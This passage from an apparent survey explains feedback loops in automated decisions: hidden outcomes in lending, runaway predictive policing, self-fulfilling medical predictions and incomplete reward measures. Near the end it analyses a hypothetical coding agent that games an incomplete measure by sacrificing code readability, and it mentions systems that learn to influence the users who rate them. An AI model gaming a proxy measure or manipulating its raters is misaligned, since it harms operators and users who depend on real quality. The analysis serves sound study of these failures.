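The proof generalizes the ten-loan example. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average of *n*′ outcomes has a standard error of 1/√*n*′. The true value is at most one standard error above the cutoff, so the estimate falls below the cutoff with probability at least 1/10 (at least 16% under the normal curve). If it does, the learner from then on refuses everyone of type *v*, observes no more of their outcomes and loses *τ* each time one of them applies.

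The theorem covers only types that are barely worth accepting, and a larger starting sample narrows that range. A clearly excellent group is much less likely to look bad by chance. The operator therefore loses little from each wrong refusal and has little reason to look for the problem, although the applicant loses the whole job or loan. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the situation can arise when a population has two subgroups with few features in common, and warn that it may systematically disadvantage a minority.

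Retraining on accepted cases can also make a system more confident in its mistake. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) construct an extreme case in which every applicant would repay. Nine-tenths of them have the feature *x* = −1 and the rest have *x* = 1. The model estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−*θx*)), where *θ* can be anything from 0 to some maximum, and the lender approves anyone with *θx* of at least 0. Trained on everyone's outcomes, the model would set *θ* to 0, and the lender would approve all applicants. But if *θ* starts slightly above 0, the lender approves only those with *x* = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their outcomes raises *θ* to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model now estimates a 0.7% chance of repayment for each rejected applicant.

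The model in this example is unrealistically crude, since it cannot represent everybody repaying. Still, the failure doesn't depend on applicants changing their behaviour or on too little data, because a million more loans to people with *x* = 1 would produce the same result.

### Tasting the apples

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1990s under the name *apple tasting*. In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) trace the name to an imaginary packing plant where someone has to learn to recognise bad apples by their appearance and can check a guess only by biting the apple. They compare this to a bank looking for card fraud, which has to investigate a payment to find out promptly whether it was fraudulent.

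The standard account is by Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000), in *Apple tasting*. Their approach starts with a learner designed for a world in which every outcome is visible, and turns some of its refusals into acceptances at random, less and less often as time goes on. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the resulting guarantee. If the original learner would make at most *M*₊ wrong acceptances and *M*₋ wrong refusals with full feedback, the converted one makes on average no more than

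*M*₊ + 2√(*T* · *M*₋)

mistakes in *T* decisions. With *M*₊ and *M*₋ both equal to 10, a learner that saw every outcome would make at most 20 mistakes, ever. Without the outcomes of refused cases, the limit is 642 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and about 6,300 in a million. The error rate falls from 6.4% to 0.6%, but the number of mistakes keeps growing. Only *M*₋ is multiplied by *T*, because wrong refusals are the mistakes the learner can't see.

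This guarantee assumes that some fixed rule separates good apples from bad ones without exception. Under the same assumption, Raman and colleagues show that the number of mistakes can stay constant, grow with √*T* or grow with *T*, depending on how rich the set of possible rules is. With full feedback, √*T* growth doesn't occur. They also extend the theory to noisy outcomes, which matter for loans because one applicant may repay while another with an identical file defaults.

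Accepting people at random spends as much on well-understood groups as on unfamiliar ones. Jiang and colleagues instead accept an applicant when

μ(*x*ᵀ*β*ₜ) + *ρ*√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*) > *c*

The first term is the current estimate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix *A* summarises the features of everyone accepted so far, and *ρ* sets the size of the bonus. For a group that shares no features with others, the square root is 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of its members the system has accepted.

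With *ρ* set to 0.5 for illustration, the bonus after ten loans is 0.16. Market traders with seven repayments in ten would score 0.86, above the 0.75 cutoff, so the lender would continue. It would stop only if five or fewer had repaid, which lowers the chance of stopping from 32% to 3%. If the traders' true repayment rate were 60% and their results matched it, the bonus would shrink enough for the lender to stop after 12 loans. Groups close to the cutoff cost the most to learn about. A group that repays 70% of the time would take just over 100 loans, at an average loss of $40 each.

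Jiang and colleagues prove that the total loss from mistakes under their full rule grows roughly with √*T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. By their guarantees, halving the average loss takes about four times as many decisions under this rule, compared with about eight times as many under a simpler plan that accepts everyone for a trial period and then fixes the policy permanently.

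Jiang and colleagues tested the method on ten public data sets in which every outcome was known, hiding the outcomes of cases the learner refused. The gains varied widely. On 1,000 German credit records, with the cutoff set so that half the applicants deserved approval, the total cost fell from 35.7 for a greedy logistic model to 20.3 for their method. On a set of bank marketing records, both had a total cost of 23.2. They tuned the amount of exploration to give the best result on each data set, which an operator can't do in advance, while the greedy learner had nothing to tune. They also cite a 2007 study of spam filtering by D. Sculley in which simple greedy learning did better than the original apple-tasting method. Permanent errors are clearly possible, but they don't always make a greedy system much worse.

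Large neural networks have no simple formula for the bonus, so Pacchiano and colleagues add the new applicant to the training data as if she had already repaid, retrain the model and check whether it now predicts that she will. If the training data includes hardly anyone like her, the invented repayment is enough to change the prediction, and the system accepts her. If it includes many similar people who defaulted, their real outcomes outweigh the invented one. Among applicants the ordinary model would have refused, this method was three to five times as likely to accept those who deserved approval as those who did not.

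These bonuses don't require random draws, so they can avoid Thompson sampling's problem of giving identical applicants different answers. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that, when outcomes follow a fixed, noiseless rule, a learner that doesn't use randomness can learn anything a randomised learner can. Grant and Leslie still prefer Thompson sampling because methods based on uncertainty bonuses can be too cautious and become competitive only after very many decisions. In their simulations, randomised methods did better.

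### Loans granted at random

Hidden outcomes also make it hard to tell how well a system is doing. The data available for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). For example, a lender can usually test a new model only on people an older model approved.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a rare kind of data to check how misleading such tests are. Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have turned down. Of these loans, 66% (about 1,300) went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% among the 39,579 applicants accepted in the usual way. Losses on the random loans help explain why so few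 lenders collect this kind of data.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that used a model to approve applicants, observed their repayments, retrained the model, and repeated this 500 times. When they tested the final model on previously accepted applicants, only 1.4% of the people it approved appeared likely to default. When they tested it on a representative sample of new applicants, the figure was 21%. The first estimate was too low because earlier versions of the model had already rejected most of the risky applicants, which kept them out of the test.

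On Monedo's data, they measured how well a model ranked applicants as the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 0.5, and their models scored about 0.8 on the random loans. Estimates of this score based only on accepted applicants were typically off by 0.12, a large error on this scale.

Their solution is to include the refused applicants in the test, with invented outcomes. If the existing model gives a refused applicant a 60% chance of defaulting, a random draw marks her as a defaulter with 60% probability. The procedure does this for every refused applicant, calculates the new model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together, and averages the results over many rounds of draws. This cut the typical error from 0.12 to 0.01. The existing model's scores are biased because it learned only from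 accepted applicants, but in the simulations even badly distorted scores gave better estimates than leaving out the refused applicants.

Lenders have long tried to train on guesses about refused applicants as well, a practice called *reject inference*, but it helped much less. The table shows the share of approved loans in the random sample that went bad, averaged over policies that approve between 20% and 40% of applicants.

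| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Approved loans that went bad |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Assume they would all have defaulted | 31.4% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 22.1% |

The last method leaves out refused applicants who differ too much from the accepted ones, because the model's predictions for them would be unreliable. It also leaves out those who are nearly the same as accepted applicants, because they add little. It then assigns outcomes only where a simple model predicts them with high confidence. In the simulation, where the researchers knew every outcome, this recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to the missing outcomes. Assuming that all refused applicants would have defaulted gave much worse results than leaving them out.

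Kozodoi and colleagues calculated that better evaluation would add more profit than better training. They estimated the profit from using each evaluation method to decide what share of applicants to approve. Assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount owed on each default, their evaluation method added $29.27 per loan, while their training method added $2.97. They call the larger gain a profit improvement of about 8%, but $29.27 is 8% of the amount lent, not of the profit. They also put the largest gain at 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be only about $21 on a $375 loan. The exact amount is therefore doubtful, and it wasn't checked against a lender's accounts. Still, it makes sense that a lender expecting far too few defaults would approve the wrong number of people.

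### Counting the rare acceptances more

An operator that sometimes accepts people at random can correct its records so that they are exactly right on average. The method, *inverse propensity weighting*, is closely related to the correction for stale data. If the system had a probability *p* of accepting a person, the operator counts her outcome as 1/*p* outcomes, so that she also represents similar people whom the system refused.

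Suppose a lender gets 100 applications from salaried workers and 100 from self-employed workers. It approves every salaried worker and gives each self-employed applicant a 20% chance of approval.

| Applicants | Chance of approval | Loans | Repaid | Weight | Weighted repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 salaried | 1 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 100 self-employed | 0.2 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 60 |

In the raw records, borrowers repaid 102 of 120 loans (85%). The weighted total is 150 repayments among 200 applicants (75%), which is the right estimate for everyone who applied.

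If the lender refuses all self-employed applicants, *p* is zero, so the weight 1/*p* is undefined, and there are no outcomes to multiply by it. The 90 repayments by salaried workers are compatible with an overall rate of anything from 45% to 95%, depending on how many of the self-employed would have repaid. A very small *p* helps little. At *p* = 0.01, the lender would make about one loan to a self-employed applicant, with a weight of 100, and the estimate would be 95% if that person repaid and 45% if not.

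This is a serious limitation, because many automated systems use a fixed cutoff. If a model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying and the cutoff is 75%, she has no chance of approval. Valdrighi and colleagues note that earlier corrections for changing populations couldn't handle such cutoffs. They instead assume the worst about refused applicants, within limits that the operator has to supply, and their method can guarantee less as those limits widen.

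Weighting also fails if the decision depended on something that the records omit. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, write the requirement as

P(*D* = 1 | *X*, *U*) > 0

where *D* = 1 means acceptance, *X* is what the records contain, and *U* is anything else that influenced the decision, such as a defendant's manner in court. Every kind of person has to have some chance of acceptance, and the analyst needs to know both *X* and *U* to calculate the weights.

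Chen and colleagues try to get around this problem by using differences between decision-makers. If a court assigns cases at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' releases provide evidence about people the strict judges would have jailed. The method gives only a range for a new model's error rate, because finding the exact rate requires a further assumption that they consider too strong. It also helps little with defendants whom every judge would jail. A lender that replaces fifty loan officers with one model loses this source of evidence, because the same model then decides every application.

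Another proposal, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, is to fill in missing outcomes where human experts consistently agree. According to Chen and colleagues, this approach assigns a bad outcome to a case that several experts would reject. That is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a prejudice, the approach adds their prejudiced judgments to the training data as fact.

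### Patrols that follow their own records

A system can also go wrong without refusing anyone. Predictive policing software uses past incidents to suggest where to send patrols. Officers record crimes in the places they visit, and these records influence the next suggestion. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop using a simple model, an urn of coloured balls.

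One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, representing the crimes recorded so far. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that she patrols A next.

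When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value rather than at one half, as it should. Every final split is equally likely if there is one ball of each colour at the start, so A might end up with 20% of the patrols or with 90%. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share of patrols approaches 100%.

This happens because the urn records the crimes found but not the number of patrols. If A gets 90% of the patrols and the crime rates are equal, officers will discover nine times as many crimes in A as in the other area, and the urn is updated as if A had nine times as much crime. The imaginary lender at least divides repayments by loans. If the police likewise divided the crimes found in each area by the number of patrols sent there, extra patrols would no longer look like extra crime.

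Ensign and colleagues correct the records without changing the prediction software. When an officer discovers a crime, the system discards the record with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to that area. Suppose that in 1,000 days an officer spends 900 in area A, where she finds 90 crimes, and 100 in area B, where she finds 11. On average, the system keeps 9 records from A (a tenth) and 9.9 from B (nine-tenths). These are in the same ratio as the true rates, 10% and 11%. They point out that this is a random version of inverse propensity weighting, since discarding most records from a heavily patrolled area has the same average effect as giving each one a low weight.

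Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on Oakland, California, using past incident records and survey-based estimates of drug use. If officers were split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents in proportion to estimated drug use, 56.7% would go to the first. In the uncorrected urn model, the first area's share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days, while in the corrected model it moved towards the right share. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the police go, reduced the uncorrected model's error but didn't remove it. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that some American police forces used. Its predictions varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right share. The correction kept them around that share, though they were still noisy.

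These results follow from the model's assumptions and don't show what any police force has done. The model has two areas and keeps only a count of crimes. It assumes that patrols don't deter crime and that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at its true rate in both areas. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are noisy and skewed by area and type of crime, and that their correction might not work with such reports. If officers made arrests for drug possession in one area and ignored it in the other, the corrected system would learn the difference in arrests and send patrols accordingly.

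## What happens when a decision changes the outcome used to judge it?

Ensign and colleagues' patrol model assumes that officers find crime without deterring it. If patrols do deter burglars, a forecast of burglaries brings officers to the area, fewer burglaries happen, and the forecast looks wrong because police acted on it. Higher interest charges can have the opposite effect by pushing a risky borrower into default, which makes a forecast of default look right. These outcomes are visible, unlike whether refused applicants would have repaid, but the operators partly caused them, and the records don't show how much.

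In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if using it changes the outcome it predicts. They note that operators who overlook this effect see only that their data keep changing, and usually respond by retraining.

### A score that comes true

Suppose that 20% of a lender's borrowers would default if nobody scored them. The lender charges more interest to borrowers with higher risk scores, and each score adds half its value to the risk. A borrower with score *s* therefore defaults with probability

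0.2 + 0.5*s*

A lender trains its first model on records from before it used scores, so the model predicts a 20% chance of default for everyone. Charging interest based on that score raises the default rate to 30%. The lender then retrains the model on the new records, which raises the score to 30%, and charging interest based on the new score raises the default rate to 35%.

| Version | Score | Default rate that follows |
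|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 35% |
| Third | 35% | 37.5% |
| Eventually | 40% | 40% |

The eventual model is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that of the people it scores at 40%, 40% default. A release gate that compared each version's scores with the defaults that followed would show the error shrinking from 10 percentage points to zero while the default rate doubled. An auditor who saw only the latest records would find a group of risky borrowers and a model that had correctly identified them.

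### Stable and best

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its weights *θ*, and write D(*θ*) for the people and outcomes the operator observes while using that model. The loss ℓ measures prediction error on a case *Z*. Retraining picks the weights that would have worked best on the current model's data:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from D(*θ*ₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same weights, as it does once the lender's score reaches 40%. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible error on the data that it brings about itself:

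*θ* minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from D(*θ*)

Retraining treats the data as fixed, whereas the search for the optimum allows for the fact that a different model would produce different data.

In the loan example, with squared error as the loss, the average error at a score of *s* is 0.2 + 0.1*s*. It is 0.24 at the stable score of 40% and 0.20 at a score of zero. The model with the lowest error therefore predicts that nobody will default, although 20% of borrowers then do. Retraining would immediately replace this model, because the records would show those defaults.

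"Best" here means only the lowest prediction error, which may have little to do with anyone's interests. If each score added 0.8 of its value to the risk instead of half, retraining would push the score towards 100%. At that point every borrower would default and the model would make no errors, so it would be stable and optimal. A system can improve its predictions by making people more predictable, much as some systems learn to influence the users who rate them.

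Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The slope of the loss changes at a rate of at least *γ* as the weights change, and at most *β* as the weights or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the lender's retraining converges as long as a score adds less than its own value to the risk. The score adds half its value, so the distance to 40% halves each round, from 20 points to 10 to 5.

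When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event always happens if its score is below one half and never happens otherwise, so the score alternates between 1 and 0 with each retraining. A traffic forecast would behave like this if every driver avoided any road where it predicted a jam.

They also prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2*Lε*/*γ* of each other, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This bound keeps the two close when predictions have only a weak effect. In the loan example, it allows the two scores to differ by up to 50 points, and they differ by 40. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error on its own data.

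Stability is therefore poor evidence that a system works well, though it may be common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a continuously updated system converges to stability if its average loss catches up with that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists retraining variants that converge faster, for example by using several earlier rounds instead of one, but reaching 40% sooner would not help the lender's borrowers.

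### False alarms that become deaths

A self-fulfilling prediction can kill a hospital patient. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. If her doctor believes the prediction and gives her painkillers instead of treatment, she may die, and the hospital will record the prediction as correct.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at one American hospital. About 10% of the patients had died. The initial model had a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it predicted death for a fifth of the patients who survived. To represent doctors who fully trusted the model, they changed the record of each of these survivors to a death and retrained the model on the altered records.

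Deaths caused by the predictions quickly outnumber those that would have happened anyway. Without the predictions, about 100 of 1,000 patients would die and 900 would survive. The model predicts death for 180 of those 900, and the predictions cause their deaths. The next model then learns from about 280 recorded deaths instead of 100.

Adam and colleagues repeatedly reset the alarm threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 20% on the training records, but the rate on unaltered test records kept rising with each update. The model's AUC, the pairwise ranking score that Kozodoi and colleagues used for borrowers, stayed stable. The model predicted death for more and more patients but hardly changed how it ranked them.

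In a year-by-year version of the simulation, a model trained on the first two years of records and never updated did better than one retrained on altered records. Without the feedback, the retrained model was much better. Retraining on only the most recent year, which an earlier study had recommended, was among the worst options. Keeping the original data in the training set slowed the damage.

The false positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time. The most effective remedy was to retrain the model without any patient whose death it had predicted. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis because real doctors don't act on every alarm and patients who get less treatment don't always die.

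A treatment cutoff can start the same cycle without a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a group of transplant patients, so they don't get ECMO and they die. Retraining then lowers the estimate for similar patients to 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records won't show it.

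### Accurate and harmful

A model can also harm patients without any retraining, while its accuracy appears to improve. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

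Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without. When the centre treated everyone, 50% of all patients survived, and the model had an AUC of 0.60 (counting ties as half). Once the centre follows the model and stops treating fast-growing tumours, overall survival falls to 40% and the AUC rises to 0.71. The AUC rises because fewer patients with fast-growing tumours survive, which widens the difference in survival between the two groups.

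A rising AUC can be a good or a bad sign, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the possibilities for a simple setting with two kinds of patient and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
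| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration is no safer a check. A proof shows that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated once doctors use it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. We should therefore expect a model that helps patients to lose its original calibration.

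The evidence consists of proofs and simulations with invented patients, so it doesn't show how often hospitals have caused such harm. But in the simulations, harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even when treatment effects weren't extreme. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found that the American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focused on predictive performance, which would not reveal the problem.

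### Patients who might have woken up

The same difficulty arises in care after cardiac arrest. Each year more than 150,000 Americans enter hospital after resuscitation, many of them in a coma. When doctors see no chance that a patient will wake, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The records show a death whether or not the doctors were right, so a model trained on these records partly learns which patients doctors believed would not wake.

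Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 international experts what would have happened to 1,431 patients from one American hospital if treatment had continued. Of these patients, 867 had died after doctors withdrew life support. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest, and doctors may have held back treatment in these cases too. Groups of three or four experts reviewed each patient's history, brain scans and brain-wave recordings. Each expert then separately estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive. The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates.

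For 518 patients (36%), every expert put the chance below 1%. For 227 (16%), every expert put it at 1% or more, and for the remaining 686 (48%), the experts disagreed about whether it was below 1%. For 86% of the patients, every estimate was below 10%. The experts knew that these patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

Anyone training a model to predict recovery has to decide how to handle patients whose outcomes are unknown. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) compared ten methods, some based on past records and others on experts' estimates. The models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance of more than 10%. The choice of method could therefore affect whether a family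 hears that there is hope, and testing the models on known outcomes could not settle which method is right.

In August 2026, Shen, Huang and colleagues measured the trade-off in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. They used 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 726 of whom had recovered, and 1,429 with unknown outcomes that experts had estimated. They trained a neural network on the known outcomes, with an adjustable penalty for disagreeing with the experts about the other patients. In the table, the versions with this penalty also gave extra weight to patients known not to have recovered. They tested every version on patients left out of its training.

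| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate penalty for disagreeing with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong penalty for disagreeing with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUC hardly differs, but the first model predicted much higher chances of recovery for the unknown patients than the experts did. Bringing the predictions closer to the experts' made them much less accurate for the known patients. Predicting the group's average recovery rate of 68% for every known patient would give a squared error of 0.218, and both models with the penalty had larger errors than that.

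Another type of model differed from the experts by an average of 14 points when the researchers counted all the unknown patients as unable to recover, and by about 40 points when they left these patients out. The pessimistic assumption is closer to expert opinion on average, but it counts some patients as unable to recover even though every expert gave them a chance. Shen and colleagues stress that the experts' estimates are guesses, so a model that matches them may still be wrong.

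### Warnings that work

A model can also look inaccurate because it helped people. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never falls. The hospital's records then show a warning and no shock, just as they would if the warning had been mistaken. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, and the hospital may stop using it.

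Retraining causes a different problem. Suppose 60% of a group would go into shock without a warning, and staff who respond to a risk score lower that rate by half the score. A score of 60% reduces the rate to 30%. The retrained model then gives a score of 30%, so staff intervene less and the rate rises to 45%. After more rounds of retraining, the score settles at 40%, where it matches the resulting rate (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4).

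The hospital's and the lender's records now both show a score of 40% and an event rate of 40%, even though the lender's model doubled the harm and the hospital's prevented a third of it. The hospital would have done better to keep its original model, which kept the event rate at 30%, although its scores looked twice as high as they should be.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining on such records, using data from 130,000 patients. One of their models predicted deaths in intensive care, with a threshold set to catch 90% of them. Its specificity was the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm. When 5% of its correct alarms prevented a death, one round of retraining cut specificity from 44% to 27%. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 60% to 48% at that rate, and to 41% when half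 of the correct alarms prevented a death.

The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of patients who had correctly been given the all-clear, to represent neglect, so successful warnings may not explain the whole decline. Marking the patients whose doctors had acted on an alarm, or dropping them from the data, did not fully restore specificity.

The damage can spread to models that other teams build later. In another simulation by Vaid and colleagues, using a model that predicted kidney injury prevented some of the deaths that follow from it. Preventing as few as 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data for a later model, which predicted death, lowered that model's specificity from 63% to 58%.

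### When feedback does no harm

Feedback matters little when predictions have a weak effect on the outcome. If a score added only 5% of its value to the risk, the lender's score would settle at 21% instead of 40%. Feedback also matters little when nobody bases decisions on the prediction, as when a hospital uses it only to describe how ill its patients are. Balcarcel and colleagues see more danger when a model influences treatment and the outcome comes long afterward.

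Some strong effects on the outcome are welcome. A septic shock warning, for example, is meant to prevent the shock it predicts. Self-fulfilling predictions can also help, as when a hospital gives a scarce new treatment to the patients with the best outlook and they do even better than predicted.

### What a randomised comparison can recover

To measure a score's effect, an operator needs outcomes from similar people whom the score did not affect. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is easy, but anything else that changed in the same period can distort the result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues instead recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives the model to randomly chosen doctors, wards or hospitals. Randomising individual patients would work less well, because a doctor who has seen the model's scores for some patients may start to treat the others differently.

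The difference in average outcomes between the two groups estimates the model's effect. Without scores, 20% of the lender's borrowers would default and 60% of the hospital's patients would go into shock. A trial with such comparison groups would show the difference between two models whose own records look identical.

A trial's estimate is an average for one version of the system, in the places and period the trial covered. It can't show whether a particular patient who died would have lived, and a good average can hide harm to a small group. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials are often expensive or unethical. A hospital could not, for example, withdraw life support at random to find out which patients would have woken up. They also note that trials can take years, during which patients and treatments change.

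A trial's result applies to the version tested, which retraining may since have replaced. A trial of the lender's first model would have shown that it raised defaults by 10 percentage points, half the eventual increase.

Trial data can also help build a better model. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend *prediction under intervention*, which estimates what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment. At the imaginary cancer centre, such a model would show that radiotherapy raises six-month survival by 20 percentage points for patients with fast-growing tumours and not at all for the others, so the centre would switch to treating the patients with fast-growing tumours. A hospital can also train this kind of model on ordinary records, but, as with inverse propensity weighting, unrecorded reasons for doctors' decisions can bias the estimates.

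## What goes wrong when the measure leaves something out?

A randomised trial can measure a system's effects only on recorded outcomes. An *incomplete measure* is an outcome measure that omits something the operator or the people affected care about. Almost every measure is incomplete, but many are still useful. An incomplete measure becomes a problem when a system learns to raise it at the expense of what it omits.

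### Ten hours of work

Suppose a coding agent has ten hours to divide between making its code correct and making it readable. If it spends *x* hours on correctness and *y* on readability, the result is worth ln *x* + ln *y* to the operator, so each additional hour on either adds less than the one before. The operator's measure includes only *x*.

| Hours on correctness | Hours on quality | Measure | True utility |
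|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

An agent that starts at (2, 8) raises the operator's utility at first. By the time it reaches (8, 2), the measure has quadrupled, but utility has fallen back to its starting level. After that, each tenfold cut in the time for quality lowers utility by about 2.3 units and raises the measure by less and less. An operator who checked only the first few rounds would have found good evidence that the measure works.

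Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this problem. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only some of them. Utility rises with every attribute, but a shared limit, such as time or money, prevents all of them from rising together. The system keeps raising its reward towards the highest possible value. If the attributes settle at fixed levels, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower it further to gain reward.

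That might still be an acceptable place to end up. Their main theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. Write *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 for the states *s* that the shared limit allows, and *U*(*s*) for their utility. The theorem requires the set

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

to be compact for every *u*. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, you reach something impossible or something worse than *u*. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimising the incomplete reward eventually takes utility below it, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The choice of algorithm makes no difference.

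Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. The designers put only the first two in the reward because they are easier to measure. As the recommender optimizes this reward, total value rises, flattens out and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes, so choosing a better pair delays the fall but doesn't prevent it.

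Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem is weaker than it may sound. It shows only that optimisation would be disastrous if the omitted attribute could fall far enough, and often it can't. Suppose a style checker rejects any code that has had less than an hour's work on quality. The agent then stops at (9, 1), with a utility of 2.20. If it started at (0.5, 9.5), where utility was 1.56, the operator has still gained. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function with a lowest value, although an incomplete measure can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

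Neth proposes a simpler condition, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it does, full optimisation leaves people worse off than before it began. With the style checker in place, the condition holds for an agent starting at (5, 5) but not for one starting at (0.5, 9.5). Operators can apply it without mathematics by asking whether they would swap their present code for perfectly tested code that hardly anyone can read, but they can't use it to predict how soon the decline would begin.

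There are several ways to limit the harm. If the system holds every omitted attribute constant, each gain in the reward is a real gain, but somebody has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. People can also revise the measure as they go. At (8, 2), moving one hour from correctness back to quality raises utility from 2.77 to 3.04, so the operator should start rewarding quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions can keep raising utility if the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Neth objects that an operator who could measure each attribute when it became relevant would have had little need for an incomplete measure. A more modest rule is to stop optimising when things get worse. This requires knowing only roughly whether things are improving, but somebody has to notice the decline, and Cursor's engineers may have only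 five hours between releases.

### Paying for part of a job

Employers had this problem long before machine learning. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the conditions under which the opponents would be right.

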